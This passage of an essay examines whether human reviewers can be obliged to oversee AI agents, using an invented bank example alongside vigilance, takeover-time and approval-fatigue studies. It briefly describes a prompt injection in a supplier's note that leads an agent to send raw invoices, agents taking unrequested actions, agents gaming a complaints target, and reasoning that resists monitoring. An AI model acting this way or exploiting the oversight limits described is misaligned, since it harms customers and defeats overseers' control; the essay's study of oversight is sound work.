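No formula settles how high the success rate has to be. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer must be effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how effective that is. It seems that the more a customer could lose, the less the bank should rely on a reviewer who misses 95% of harmful payments, but that high stakes don't release her from trying. A lifeguard who has only a 5% chance of reaching a drowning child should still swim out if it is safe to do so. The reviewer's low success rate is a better objection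 to the bank's claim that its customers are safe than to her duty to look.

### Each payment, but not all of them

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake can run out of time. Suppose that on a quieter day 100 payments reach her in an hour, and a proper check takes three minutes. She can check any one of them, but only 20 in total. If A₁ is checking the first payment, A₂ checking the second, and so on, then:

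C(A₁), C(A₂), …, C(A₁₀₀), but ¬C(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₁₀₀)

After a fraud, her manager could point to any one of the payments and truthfully say, "You could have checked this one." That does not seem to mean she had a duty to check each of them, because she would then have had a duty to check them all. She could not have done that, so "ought implies can" rules out such a duty.

The better view is that she has no duty to check each payment. The bank could reply that she has 100 separate duties, each of which she can fulfil, and no further duty to fulfil them all. That is consistent with the letter of the principle, but she would then breach at least 80 duties an hour however well she worked, and it is hard to see why that is any fairer than a single impossible duty.

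She still has a duty to make about 20 proper checks and to choose them sensibly. If she spent the hour on small refunds to regular customers while a large transfer to a new account was waiting, the bank could blame her for choosing badly. If she chose well and the fraud was in payment 57, which she hadn't checked, the customer could still say that she might have checked it, but she would have had to skip another payment that was at least as important to check.

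Even if she ought to check and approve each of the other 80 payments, it may not follow that she ought to approve them. Estlund discusses an example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter in which Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review, but if he accepts, he will never write it. Many people think that he therefore ought not to accept, even though he ought to accept and write. Estlund does not take a side on that, and argues only that a duty to do two things together does not entail a duty to do one of them alone.

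Likewise, approving a payment without checking it does not fulfil half of the reviewer's duty. It may be worse than doing nothing, because others will take the approval to mean that someone has checked. Unless the bank has decided that certain payments can go out without a check, she should hold the ones she hasn't reached and report that they are unchecked. The bank may not like the resulting queue, but it shows that the bank hasn't paid for enough checking to cover every payment that needs it.

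### Is a lapse of attention a "cannot" or a "did not"?

Now suppose the reviewer has enough time and a clear warning on her screen, but her mind wanders and she approves the payment. Was she unable to notice the warning, or did she just not notice it?

Estlund distinguishes being unable to do something from being unable to bring oneself to do it. Bill dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to dispose of it properly. He wishes he had more willpower, but he can't bring himself to change. Estlund thinks Bill still has a duty to dispose of it properly because he is able to: he would succeed if he tried and did not give up. But Estlund thinks people are unable to stay awake for four days straight, because even those who keep trying tend to fail.

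A reviewer who watches football on her phone because the payments bore her is like Bill. She could have kept her eyes on the payments, and "I couldn't bring myself to" is no defence. A reviewer who loses focus after trying to concentrate for hours is more like someone trying to stay awake for four days.

Someone who involuntarily loses concentration seems to have failed despite trying, though this can look like giving up. People whose minds wander have not decided to stop trying, and neither have people who nod off on the third night, whom Estlund does not count as giving up. If losing concentration did count as giving up, Estlund's definition would imply that anyone can watch a screen for twelve hours, since anyone who did not give up would succeed.

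Estlund also argues that a motivational failing doesn't become an excuse by being common. If Bill's selfishness doesn't excuse him, it wouldn't excuse him if everyone were equally selfish. With attention, however, other people's performance matters because it is evidence of what a person can achieve by trying. If almost every conscientious reviewer starts to miss warnings after a certain time, the next reviewer who misses one was probably unable to keep her concentration. How long people can keep watch therefore has to be measured.

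A single lapse early in the shift is harder to classify. A golfer who misses an easy putt was still able to sink it. Similarly, a rested reviewer who misses one obvious warning in a thousand was probably able to notice it, so "ought implies can" doesn't remove her duty. She may still have an excuse, since even very careful people make occasional mistakes.

Estlund's distinction is controversial. Southwood argues that Estlund's objection to limiting duties by human nature fails. Estlund also concludes that Bill is able to fulfil his duty partly from the judgment that he has one, which won't persuade anyone who thinks we must first decide whether Bill is able. And Estlund sets aside phobias, addictions and compulsions, which may be real inabilities. But we can judge the easy cases without settling this dispute. Few people would excuse the reviewer who was watching football or blame the one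 who could not have stayed alert however hard she tried.

### Tracking and tracing

These accounts all concern what the overseer can do. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different approach, meaningful human control, which concerns whether the whole arrangement of people and machines responds to the right reasons. It has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. If a fraudster changes the account number on an invoice, that is a reason not to pay it. The system does not track that reason if the agents pay the invoice anyway and nobody intervenes. It does track the reason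 if the agents hold every invoice with a new account number until someone has phoned the supplier, even if the reviewer is away.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its capabilities and possible effects. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 with a test driver on board. He explains that naming the driver responsible would not satisfy tracing unless the driver had suitable training and the system made it feasible to act on that responsibility.

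Tracking has its own difficulty because the relevant reasons may not favour a single action. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination". Holding a suspicious payment for a day might protect a customer but leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff, and sensible people could disagree about which matters more. Since such a case has no single right answer, the reviewer can't have a duty to find one, but she can have a duty to choose an option she could reasonably defend.

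Meaningful human control also covers defects in the system, which the four conditions leave out. An overseer could meet all four and still spend her day correcting agents that ignore obvious signs of fraud, which counts as a defect under the tracking condition. But tracking and tracing can't replace an account of what the overseer herself is able to do. An engineer at the software company might understand the agents well enough to satisfy tracing, but that would not help the overseer recognise a fraudulent payment.

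Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues close part of this gap with a further requirement, adapted from Frank Flemisch and others. People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

They count time and tools as part of ability. At the bank, the order is reversed. The reviewer can recognise only some of the harmful payments, but she has the authority to reject any payment and is responsible for every harmful one that gets through. More authority would not help, since she can already reject any payment. The bank would have to reduce her responsibility or help her recognise more of the harmful payments.

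## How well can people monitor and interrupt automated systems?

Whether a reviewer was able to notice a warning depends partly on how long people can keep watch. Psychologists have measured this since the 1940s, and researchers have recently begun to measure how well people supervise AI agents. People performed poorly in most of these studies. But in several experiments they did much better when the researchers changed the screen or told them how they were doing, so some of the failures show only what people cannot do under present conditions.

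### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, radar operators in the Royal Air Force spent hours looking for faint echoes from submarines, and often missed them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory experiment, published in 1948. People watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours, one small step a second, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

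People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline in Mackworth's experiment came early, so cutting a shift from two hours to one would not have prevented it.

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued against the idea that people's attention lapses during monitoring because they get bored and stop trying. Part of their evidence is that people report a heavy workload after such tasks. If they are right, many lapses late in a shift happen despite effort, like nodding off on the third night without sleep.

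But even in the last half-hour, Mackworth's watchers caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. The vigilance decrement is a good reason not to expect anyone to catch everything, but it does not show that people cannot watch a screen.

The bank reviewer does a version of this task when she monitors the 50 agents as a whole, since days may pass before one of them misbehaves. Approving payments is different because she has to respond to each one, even if she does so without thinking.

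### Taking back control

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described a further problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators of an automated plant must watch the machine and take over when it fails, but they no longer get the daily practice that kept their skills fresh. They also need more skill than before, because automation handles the ordinary situations and leaves them the unusual ones. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise regularly on a simulator.

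Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for oversight in which a person takes over when an AI system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. They note that the person needs to understand the situation well enough to take control safely.

The best measurements of handover come from automated driving. Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control after an automated system hands it back. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average of about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. Takeover times also varied more between drivers where the average was longer.

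Takeover times vary widely between drivers, even within the same study. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over from the automated system when there was no emergency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

For a duty to intervene, the variation in how long drivers need to take over matters more than the average. If a car gives 2.7 seconds' warning, a driver who needs six seconds cannot take over in time, no matter how quickly others could. A manufacturer that wants nearly everyone to be able to take over must give enough warning for slow drivers.

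These figures probably understate the problem for someone who oversees AI agents. Studies usually stop measuring takeover time when the driver first brakes or steers, which she may do before she understands what is happening. A driver can also see the road, while a reviewer alerted that agent 31 is behaving strangely first has to find out what it has been doing.

### Accepting work that looks finished

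Oversight often fails even when people have plenty of time, because they see no reason to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 people with at least basic programming skills could oversee a coding agent.

Each participant had six tasks in which the agent wrote a short piece of code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it contained a "silent defect", an error that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee the code was right. Participants could read the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent, and they decided when to move on.

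Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on repairs.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence about how quickly the effect fades.

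Dissanayake and colleagues did not ask anyone to check the same code without an agent, so their experiment cannot separate misplaced trust in a machine from the ordinary difficulty of finding bugs. Either way, their result is a problem for the seemingly easy duty to stop and ask for help when unsure. A reviewer who can't tell whether a payment is harmful can still hold it, but only if she notices that she doesn't know, and Dissanayake's participants usually thought they knew.

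Professionals also check less than they could. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview-style study of software developers, reports that they settle for "good-enough" supervision and review an agent's work using rules of thumb. The study calls these rules necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because the agents produce too much for anyone to review completely. This plausibly excuses the developers, but customers who assume that someone has read everything may not know about these rules.

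### Approving the fiftieth request

Many organisations rely on people to catch agents' mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. People who have to approve many steps may develop approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve.

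*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an Anthropic article about the company's coding agent, describes a large experiment on approvals. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent, which asked for permission before it ran commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

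Anthropic was replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial reason to show that people handle them badly. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. And people who had already answered 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Still, even the early figure of 17% is very low, and fatigue can hardly be the main reason for it.

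Anthropic also reports that ordinary users approve 97% of requests. This is weaker evidence of carelessness because most requests are probably safe, so users ought to approve them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who do not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the unrequested ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

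Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Excluding the phone call, the share is still 32%, and about a third let the assistant read private messages. Eighteen decisions are too few to tire anyone, so this too suggests that people approve things they shouldn't well before they get tired.

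One reason is that approval requests often leave out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports show that some people who receive too many requests stop reading them altogether, but they do not show how often review fails, because people who report problems are not a random sample of users.

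Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

However, people who approve fewer steps may care just as much. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of how people use its agent. The study found that experienced users let the agent work longer without approval but interrupted it more often. They may have learned to save their attention for moments when something looks wrong. We can't tell from the number of interruptions whether they interrupted at the right moments, and the silent defects show how much can go wrong while everything looks fine.

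### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise agents get less practice at the underlying work and at thinking critically about it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve anything fluent, and agents trained on those approvals learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

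This position paper argues from other people's research, and the feedback loop it describes is a prediction. Dissanayake's results support part of the argument. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. So overseers seem to need skill at the work itself, and using agents often does not replace it. But the experiment does not show that supervising agents causes this skill to fade. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same people over months or years.

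Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people documents to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while a long plan is under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their argument explains why overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that nobody will get better at it.

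Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, describe "oversight saturation". Agents act faster than people can review, and the volume grows with the number of agents. Reviewers then begin to trust the output, approve by reflex and eventually disengage. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on unnoticed long before any harm occurs. They do not measure how quickly it happens, but the mismatch between the number of requests and the time to review them can be calculated without an experiment.

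### How many reviewers does the bank need?

Suppose that each of the invented bank's 50 agents makes two approval requests an hour. The reviewer then receives 100 requests an hour, as on the quieter day described earlier, and has 36 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, because she has to compare the invoice with the supplier's records and perhaps phone someone, the number of reviewers the bank needs is:

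(50 × 2 × 5) ÷ 60 ≈ 8.3

One reviewer can properly check only 12 of the 100 payments, so the bank needs nine reviewers. With the three-minute check assumed earlier, it would need five.

Even nine reviewers is a minimum, because they would spend 500 of their 540 available minutes each hour checking payments, which leaves little spare time to cover breaks, sickness or a busy hour. If each reviewer rests for ten minutes in every hour, the bank needs ten. If reviewers alternate half an hour of checking with half an hour of something else, it needs 17.

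The bank could also have people check fewer payments. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and keeping people for actions that are irreversible, unusual or costly. If rules could safely clear 80 of the 100 payments, the other 20 would take 100 minutes, and two reviewers would be enough. But customers would then depend on the rules to sort payments correctly. If the rules treat every invoice from a regular supplier as low-risk, nobody will check an invoice on which a fraudster has changed the account number.

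Choosing a better agent may also help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A bank that compared the two on accuracy alone would miss that the second gives its reviewers about a quarter less work.

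*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) likewise treats human attention as limited. In its example, a reviewer who sees five requests reads each one, while a reviewer who has reached the three-hundredth approves by habit. More requests for approval can therefore make a system less safe. This result comes from a model of how reviewers tire, not from observing them, but Anthropic's testers behaved much as the model assumes.

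### What helps, and by how much?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that better information made a large difference for requests that look harmless on their own. In an example from their paper, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Nothing in the request reveals the problem, because the user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary.

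Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
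| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The best screen more than halved the share of harmful requests that people approved. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Rearranging the same facts also seemed to help, but that effect may be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a harmful request depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 with either of the two fuller screens.

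One reviewer with a good screen may not be enough for the bank, even though 33 seconds is less than 36. Hossain's volunteers still approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. They also worked for only about 20 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how reviewers would perform in the seventh hour of a shift.

They also rejected about 14% of the legitimate requests. At the bank, where nearly all payments are legitimate, the same rate would mean about 14 wrongly rejected payments an hour. A reviewer who rarely sees a harmful payment would probably learn to reject fewer payments, and might then miss more of the harmful ones.

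Feedback may help as much as information. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Participants had also had more practice by then, and all of them received feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback. In Mackworth's clock test, people who learned straight away whether they had spotted a jump also kept up their performance much better. So did people who alternated half-hours of watching and rest, which is some evidence for rotating reviewers between tasks.

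Letting people set rules in advance has also had disappointing results. Some participants in Yan's experiment could tell the assistant to allow a kind of action, never do it, or ask first. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who had to review every action. Yan compared complete designs, so it is hard to say why, but fewer requests don't guarantee that people will read them more carefully.

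Tools for finding errors can also give people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of displaying an agent's steps, in one case with 12 employees of a large technology firm. According to the summary of the results in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a display meant to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

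Alerts work well when they are accurate and infrequent. Dissanayake's participants readily recognised faulty code when a failed check pointed to the fault. But cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones, according to Srikumar and Nguyen's opinion article *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026). A similar alert system would give the bank reviewer a second queue to work through.

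Mitchell and colleagues recommend many other measures, including enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. They give no figures for how much each would improve oversight of agents, so a bank that adopts them should measure the results.

One of their proposals, also made by Reid and colleagues, is to plant known errors among the real requests and count how many the reviewer catches. Reid and colleagues also propose having people examine past cases with enough time and resources, to see how much more they find than reviewers do under the normal load. If the bank's reviewer misses a fraudulent invoice in 36 seconds but finds it in five minutes, she was unable to catch it at that pace, and the bank could give her the time she needs by hiring more reviewers or sending her fewer payments. If she still can't find it with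 a whole afternoon and every record the bank has, more time will not help her.

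## Can someone be obliged to oversee reasoning they cannot understand?

A reviewer may have a whole afternoon and every record the bank holds, and still not know enough to tell whether a payment is fraudulent. AI agents make this problem common, because even the people who build them often can't explain why an agent did one thing rather than another.

Philosophers usually think that a person can deserve blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Under the knowledge requirement, called the epistemic condition, a responsible person must know, or be able to find out, what matters to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. Whether John is to blame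 seems to depend on whether he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow from it, and what else he could have done. If he thought the button was a light switch, he didn't know he was starting a treadmill.

The bank reviewer is in a similar position when she approves a transfer to a fraudster. She knows that sending money to fraudsters is wrong and that she could reject the payment, but she thinks the money is going to a supplier.

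The epistemic condition applies to praise and blame, so it doesn't settle whether she had a duty to stop the payment but a good excuse for failing, or had no such duty. The answer depends on what she doesn't know and on whether ignorance can make a person unable to act.

### Mechanism, reason and correctness

People who call an AI system a "black box" may mean that nobody can trace how its internal calculations produce its behaviour. They may mean that nobody knows its reason for a particular output, such as why an agent chose a certain account for an invoice. Or they may mean that nobody can tell whether the output is correct. A person who does not know the mechanism or the reason can still know whether the output is correct.

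A customs officer who works with a sniffer dog may know very little about how a dog's nose works. When the dog sits down beside a suitcase, she doesn't know what it has smelled, but she can open the suitcase to find out.

A reviewer checking a payment proposed by an AI agent can phone the supplier, on a number the bank already has, and ask whether its account has changed. She can do that without knowing anything about neural networks or why the agent proposed the payment. Her duty to stop incorrect invoices requires only that she can find out which ones are incorrect. So the fact that nobody understands how AI agents work doesn't show that nobody can have a duty to oversee them.

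Knowing the agent's reason may not even help an overseer judge whether its action is correct. An agent might pay the right supplier for a silly reason, such as a word in a file name. Another might pay a fraudster because it read a convincing email saying that the supplier had changed banks, which sounds like a sensible reason.

However, a reviewer cannot always check an output against the facts. Suppose an agent proposes to freeze a customer's account because it predicts that he will commit fraud next month. The reviewer can't find out today whether he will, so she has to ask what the prediction is based on. If the only answer is a pattern across four thousand variables, she has nothing to examine. She then can't have a duty to judge whether the prediction is sound, though she may well have a duty not to approve the freeze.

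Reasons also matter more when she monitors the agents as a whole. Ten refunds might each comply with the bank's rules even though the agent issued them only to reach a target for closing complaints. Someone who checks the refunds one at a time will find nothing wrong.

### Can ignorance make someone unable to act?

In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) argued that not knowing how to do something can make a person unable to do it. She was arguing against objective consequentialism, the view that people always ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. Suppose something important depends on a novice beating the chess champion Anatoly Karpov. She can make any legal move, and some series of legal moves would beat him, but she doesn't know which, so she can't beat him. By "ought implies can", she has no duty to beat him. Howard-Snyder thinks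 people are in much the same position when it comes to bringing about the best consequences. Some series of actions would do it, but nobody knows which, so nobody has a duty to do it.

Erik Carlson replied in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999) by comparing the problem to opening a safe without knowing its ten-digit combination. You can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, and dialling the right ones would open the safe, so perhaps you can open it.

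The two philosophers rely on different requirements for ability. Where C(A) again means that a person is able to do A, they are roughly:

Howard-Snyder: C(A) only if she would probably do A if she tried to do A.

Carlson holds that a person can do A only if there is some action B such that she would do A by doing B and would succeed in doing B if she tried.

Suppose one of the bank's agents will send a customer's savings to a fraudster at some point in an eight-hour shift. The reviewer can prevent this by pressing "stop" in the minute before the transfer, but nothing on her screen shows when that minute is. The bank allows her only one stop per shift because each one delays thousands of payments.

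The right minute turns out to be 2:46. She is able to press "stop" at 2:46, and doing so would prevent the theft, so she meets Carlson's requirement, but she doesn't meet Howard-Snyder's. If she tried to prevent the theft, she would have to guess the minute, and with 480 minutes in the shift, her chance of guessing correctly is about 0.2%.

Andrić (2016), who reviewed the debate, sides with Howard-Snyder and cites an example by Eric Wiland. Anyone who can type could type the words of an article explaining how to cure AIDS. If that made people able to write the article, they would presumably have a duty to write it, given how many lives it would save. But nobody thinks that most of us are neglecting this duty, so being able to type the words doesn't make us able to write the article. By the same reasoning, being able to press "stop" at 2:46 doesn't make the reviewer able to prevent the theft.

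Whether the reviewer can prevent the theft is less clear when she has some information. Suppose she learns from an alert that it will happen in the next ten minutes, which raises her chance of preventing it to 10%. Howard-Snyder suggests in one place that a person can do something only if trying would make success very likely, and in another that trying need only make success significantly more likely. The reviewer still can't prevent the theft by the stricter standard, but she arguably can by the looser one. Either way, she ought to use the alert, because she is able to pick a minute out of ten, which is much better than picking one out of 480.

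Carlson has another objection that is harder to answer. Even if the novice can't beat Karpov, objective consequentialism could require her to move a certain pawn, then a certain knight, and so on. She can make each of those moves, so "ought implies can" doesn't rule out a duty to make them.

Howard-Snyder, who answered her critics in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999), objects that the theory would then be a huge list of duties with nothing in common. One person would have to move a pawn, and another to check his email. Andrić thinks the duties do have something in common, because each required action has better consequences than the alternatives. This makes each action a duty, but it is not a further instruction that people have to be able to follow.

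The bank could similarly argue that the reviewer's duty was to press "stop" at 2:46, which she was able to do, and not to work out when the theft would happen.

This is consistent with "ought implies can", but it doesn't help the bank much. The bank couldn't have given her that duty at the start of her shift, because it didn't know about 2:46 either. It told her to stop harmful transfers, and that instruction protects customers only if she can follow it. Andrić accepts that the novice could complain that she didn't know which move she ought to make, but treats this as separate from whether she could make it. For an overseer, knowing which action to take matters most. If the reviewer did breach a duty to press "stop" at 2:46, the epistemic condition would excuse her, because she had no way to know about that duty.

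### Ignorance that is the overseer's own fault

The reviewer skipped a training session on changed account numbers that might have helped her recognise the fraud, so her ignorance may be her own fault. Howard-Snyder accepts that neither ignorance nor inability excuses people who brought it on themselves.

The philosopher Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant of the wrong she later commits. For example, John might have thrown away the instruction booklet he received when he started work at the gym, or ignored a warning sign above the button.

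Philosophers disagree about how much blame such a person deserves. In Smith's (1983) terms, conservatives hold that culpable ignorance is no excuse, moderates that it is a partial excuse, and liberals that it is a full excuse.

Suppose two reviewers skip the training, and only one of them later receives a fraudulent invoice, which she approves. A liberal would blame both equally for skipping the training, while a conservative would also blame the unlucky reviewer for the customer's loss. The liberal and the conservative can agree that both reviewers had a duty to attend the training and were able to do so, but they disagree about how much blame follows from breaching that duty.

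Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue, more radically, that a person is to blame for a benighting act only if she knew at the time that it was wrong. If the reviewer honestly thought the training was a waste of time, they would look for an earlier act that explains why she thought so and ask whether she knew that act was wrong. She is to blame only if this search reaches something she did while fully aware that she shouldn't. People seldom do wrong with such awareness, so on this view much of the blame for ignorant wrongdoing is undeserved.

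Most philosophers think this goes too far. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William FitzPatrick gives the example of Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who believes that his methods are aggressive but permissible. FitzPatrick thinks Potter is to blame for not knowing better if he had the ability and opportunity to find out but failed to because of vices such as arrogance or laziness. Neil Levy objects that it isn't reasonable to expect Potter to question his methods when, given what he believes, he has no reason to.

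The bank can avoid much of this dispute by telling its reviewers why the training matters. A reviewer who then skips it can hardly claim she saw nothing wrong with doing so.

The philosophers whom the encyclopedia calls "capacitarians" believe that people can be to blame for failing to notice or remember something, even if they did nothing wrong earlier, but only if they were capable of doing so and nothing significant got in their way. On this view, "ought to have known" implies "could have known". If neither training nor the bank's records could have revealed the fraud, the reviewer is not to blame for not knowing about it.

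### When should an overseer ask, and when should she refuse?

People can't know something just by deciding to, but they can decide to look for information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly distinguishes norms that require awareness from duties of inquiry, which require people to gather information. A duty of inquiry is easier to reconcile with opaque reasoning, because a reviewer can ask questions even when she can't find the answer.

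She can't investigate every payment, so she needs a reason to investigate this one, such as a new account number or an unusually large sum. She also needs an inquiry that could change her mind. Asking the agent whether it is sure will probably achieve little. Phoning the number printed on the suspicious invoice could be worse than doing nothing, since the fraudster may answer.

If she has asked and still doesn't know, she has to either approve the payment or hold it. Alexander Guerrero appeals to a principle of restraint in the face of possible harm to argue that someone who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, even if the uncertainty is not their fault. So blameless ignorance excuses the reviewer if she had no suspicion, but it may not excuse her if she suspected fraud and approved the payment anyway.

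Restraint has costs too, however, because an honest supplier may be waiting for the money. Let p be the probability that a payment is harmful, L the loss if a harmful payment goes out, and D the cost of delaying a legitimate one. If holding a harmful payment prevents the whole loss, then holding is better on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × D

Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and delaying a legitimate payment costs €30. For a €20,000 invoice, the expected loss from approving it is €200 and the expected cost of holding it is €29.70, so the overseer should hold it. For a €100 refund, the expected loss from approving it is only €1, so she should approve it.

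The bank should work out these thresholds in advance, since it has better information about p than a reviewer who has 36 seconds. It should also consider how much a loss would harm the customer, as well as the amount, because losing €20,000 is much worse for a retired customer with no other savings than for a supermarket chain.

When an agent proposes to freeze a predicted fraudster's account, the reviewer and the bank may both be unable to estimate p. But they can easily foresee that wrongly freezing the account could leave him unable to pay his rent. If nobody can give the reviewer a reason she can examine, she should refuse to approve the freeze and pass the case to someone who can investigate it.

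### Do explanations help?

When an agent's reasoning is opaque, having it explain itself helps a reviewer catch errors only if the explanation gives evidence about whether the output is correct. The fuller screens that helped Hossain's volunteers reject harmful requests provided this evidence by letting people compare a request with the user's original instructions and see for themselves that the two didn't match.

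An agent's account of its reasons is weaker evidence, since it comes from the system whose judgement is in question. A fluent explanation may persuade people that they have checked something when they have only read about it. The written reasoning that many models produce before they act can contain useful clues, but overseers can't rely on it as a complete record. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model of that name is substantially harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning than GPT-5.6.

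Another approach is to give people less to work out. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Participants had up to seven seconds in each emergency to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A support system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group.

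People with only one available action made better and faster decisions than the other groups, but they felt less knowledgeable, and less responsible when the drone crashed. Cutting the options from six to two made no significant difference to how responsible people felt or how well they decided, so safety improved only when they had no real choice.

These participants seem to have judged their situation correctly, although how responsible people feel is not a measure of how responsible they are. Someone who can only confirm the machine's choice contributes little to the decision. The participants could reject the last remaining action, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suspect that rejecting it was no real alternative because doing so wouldn't have resolved the emergency.

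The experiment doesn't show whether people would have caught a bad recommendation. The support system was accurate by design, except that in the final emergency every action led to a crash. A bank with a system that accurate would hardly need a reviewer. But if the system sometimes makes mistakes, the reviewer needs some way to recognise them.

### Grounds for contesting an output

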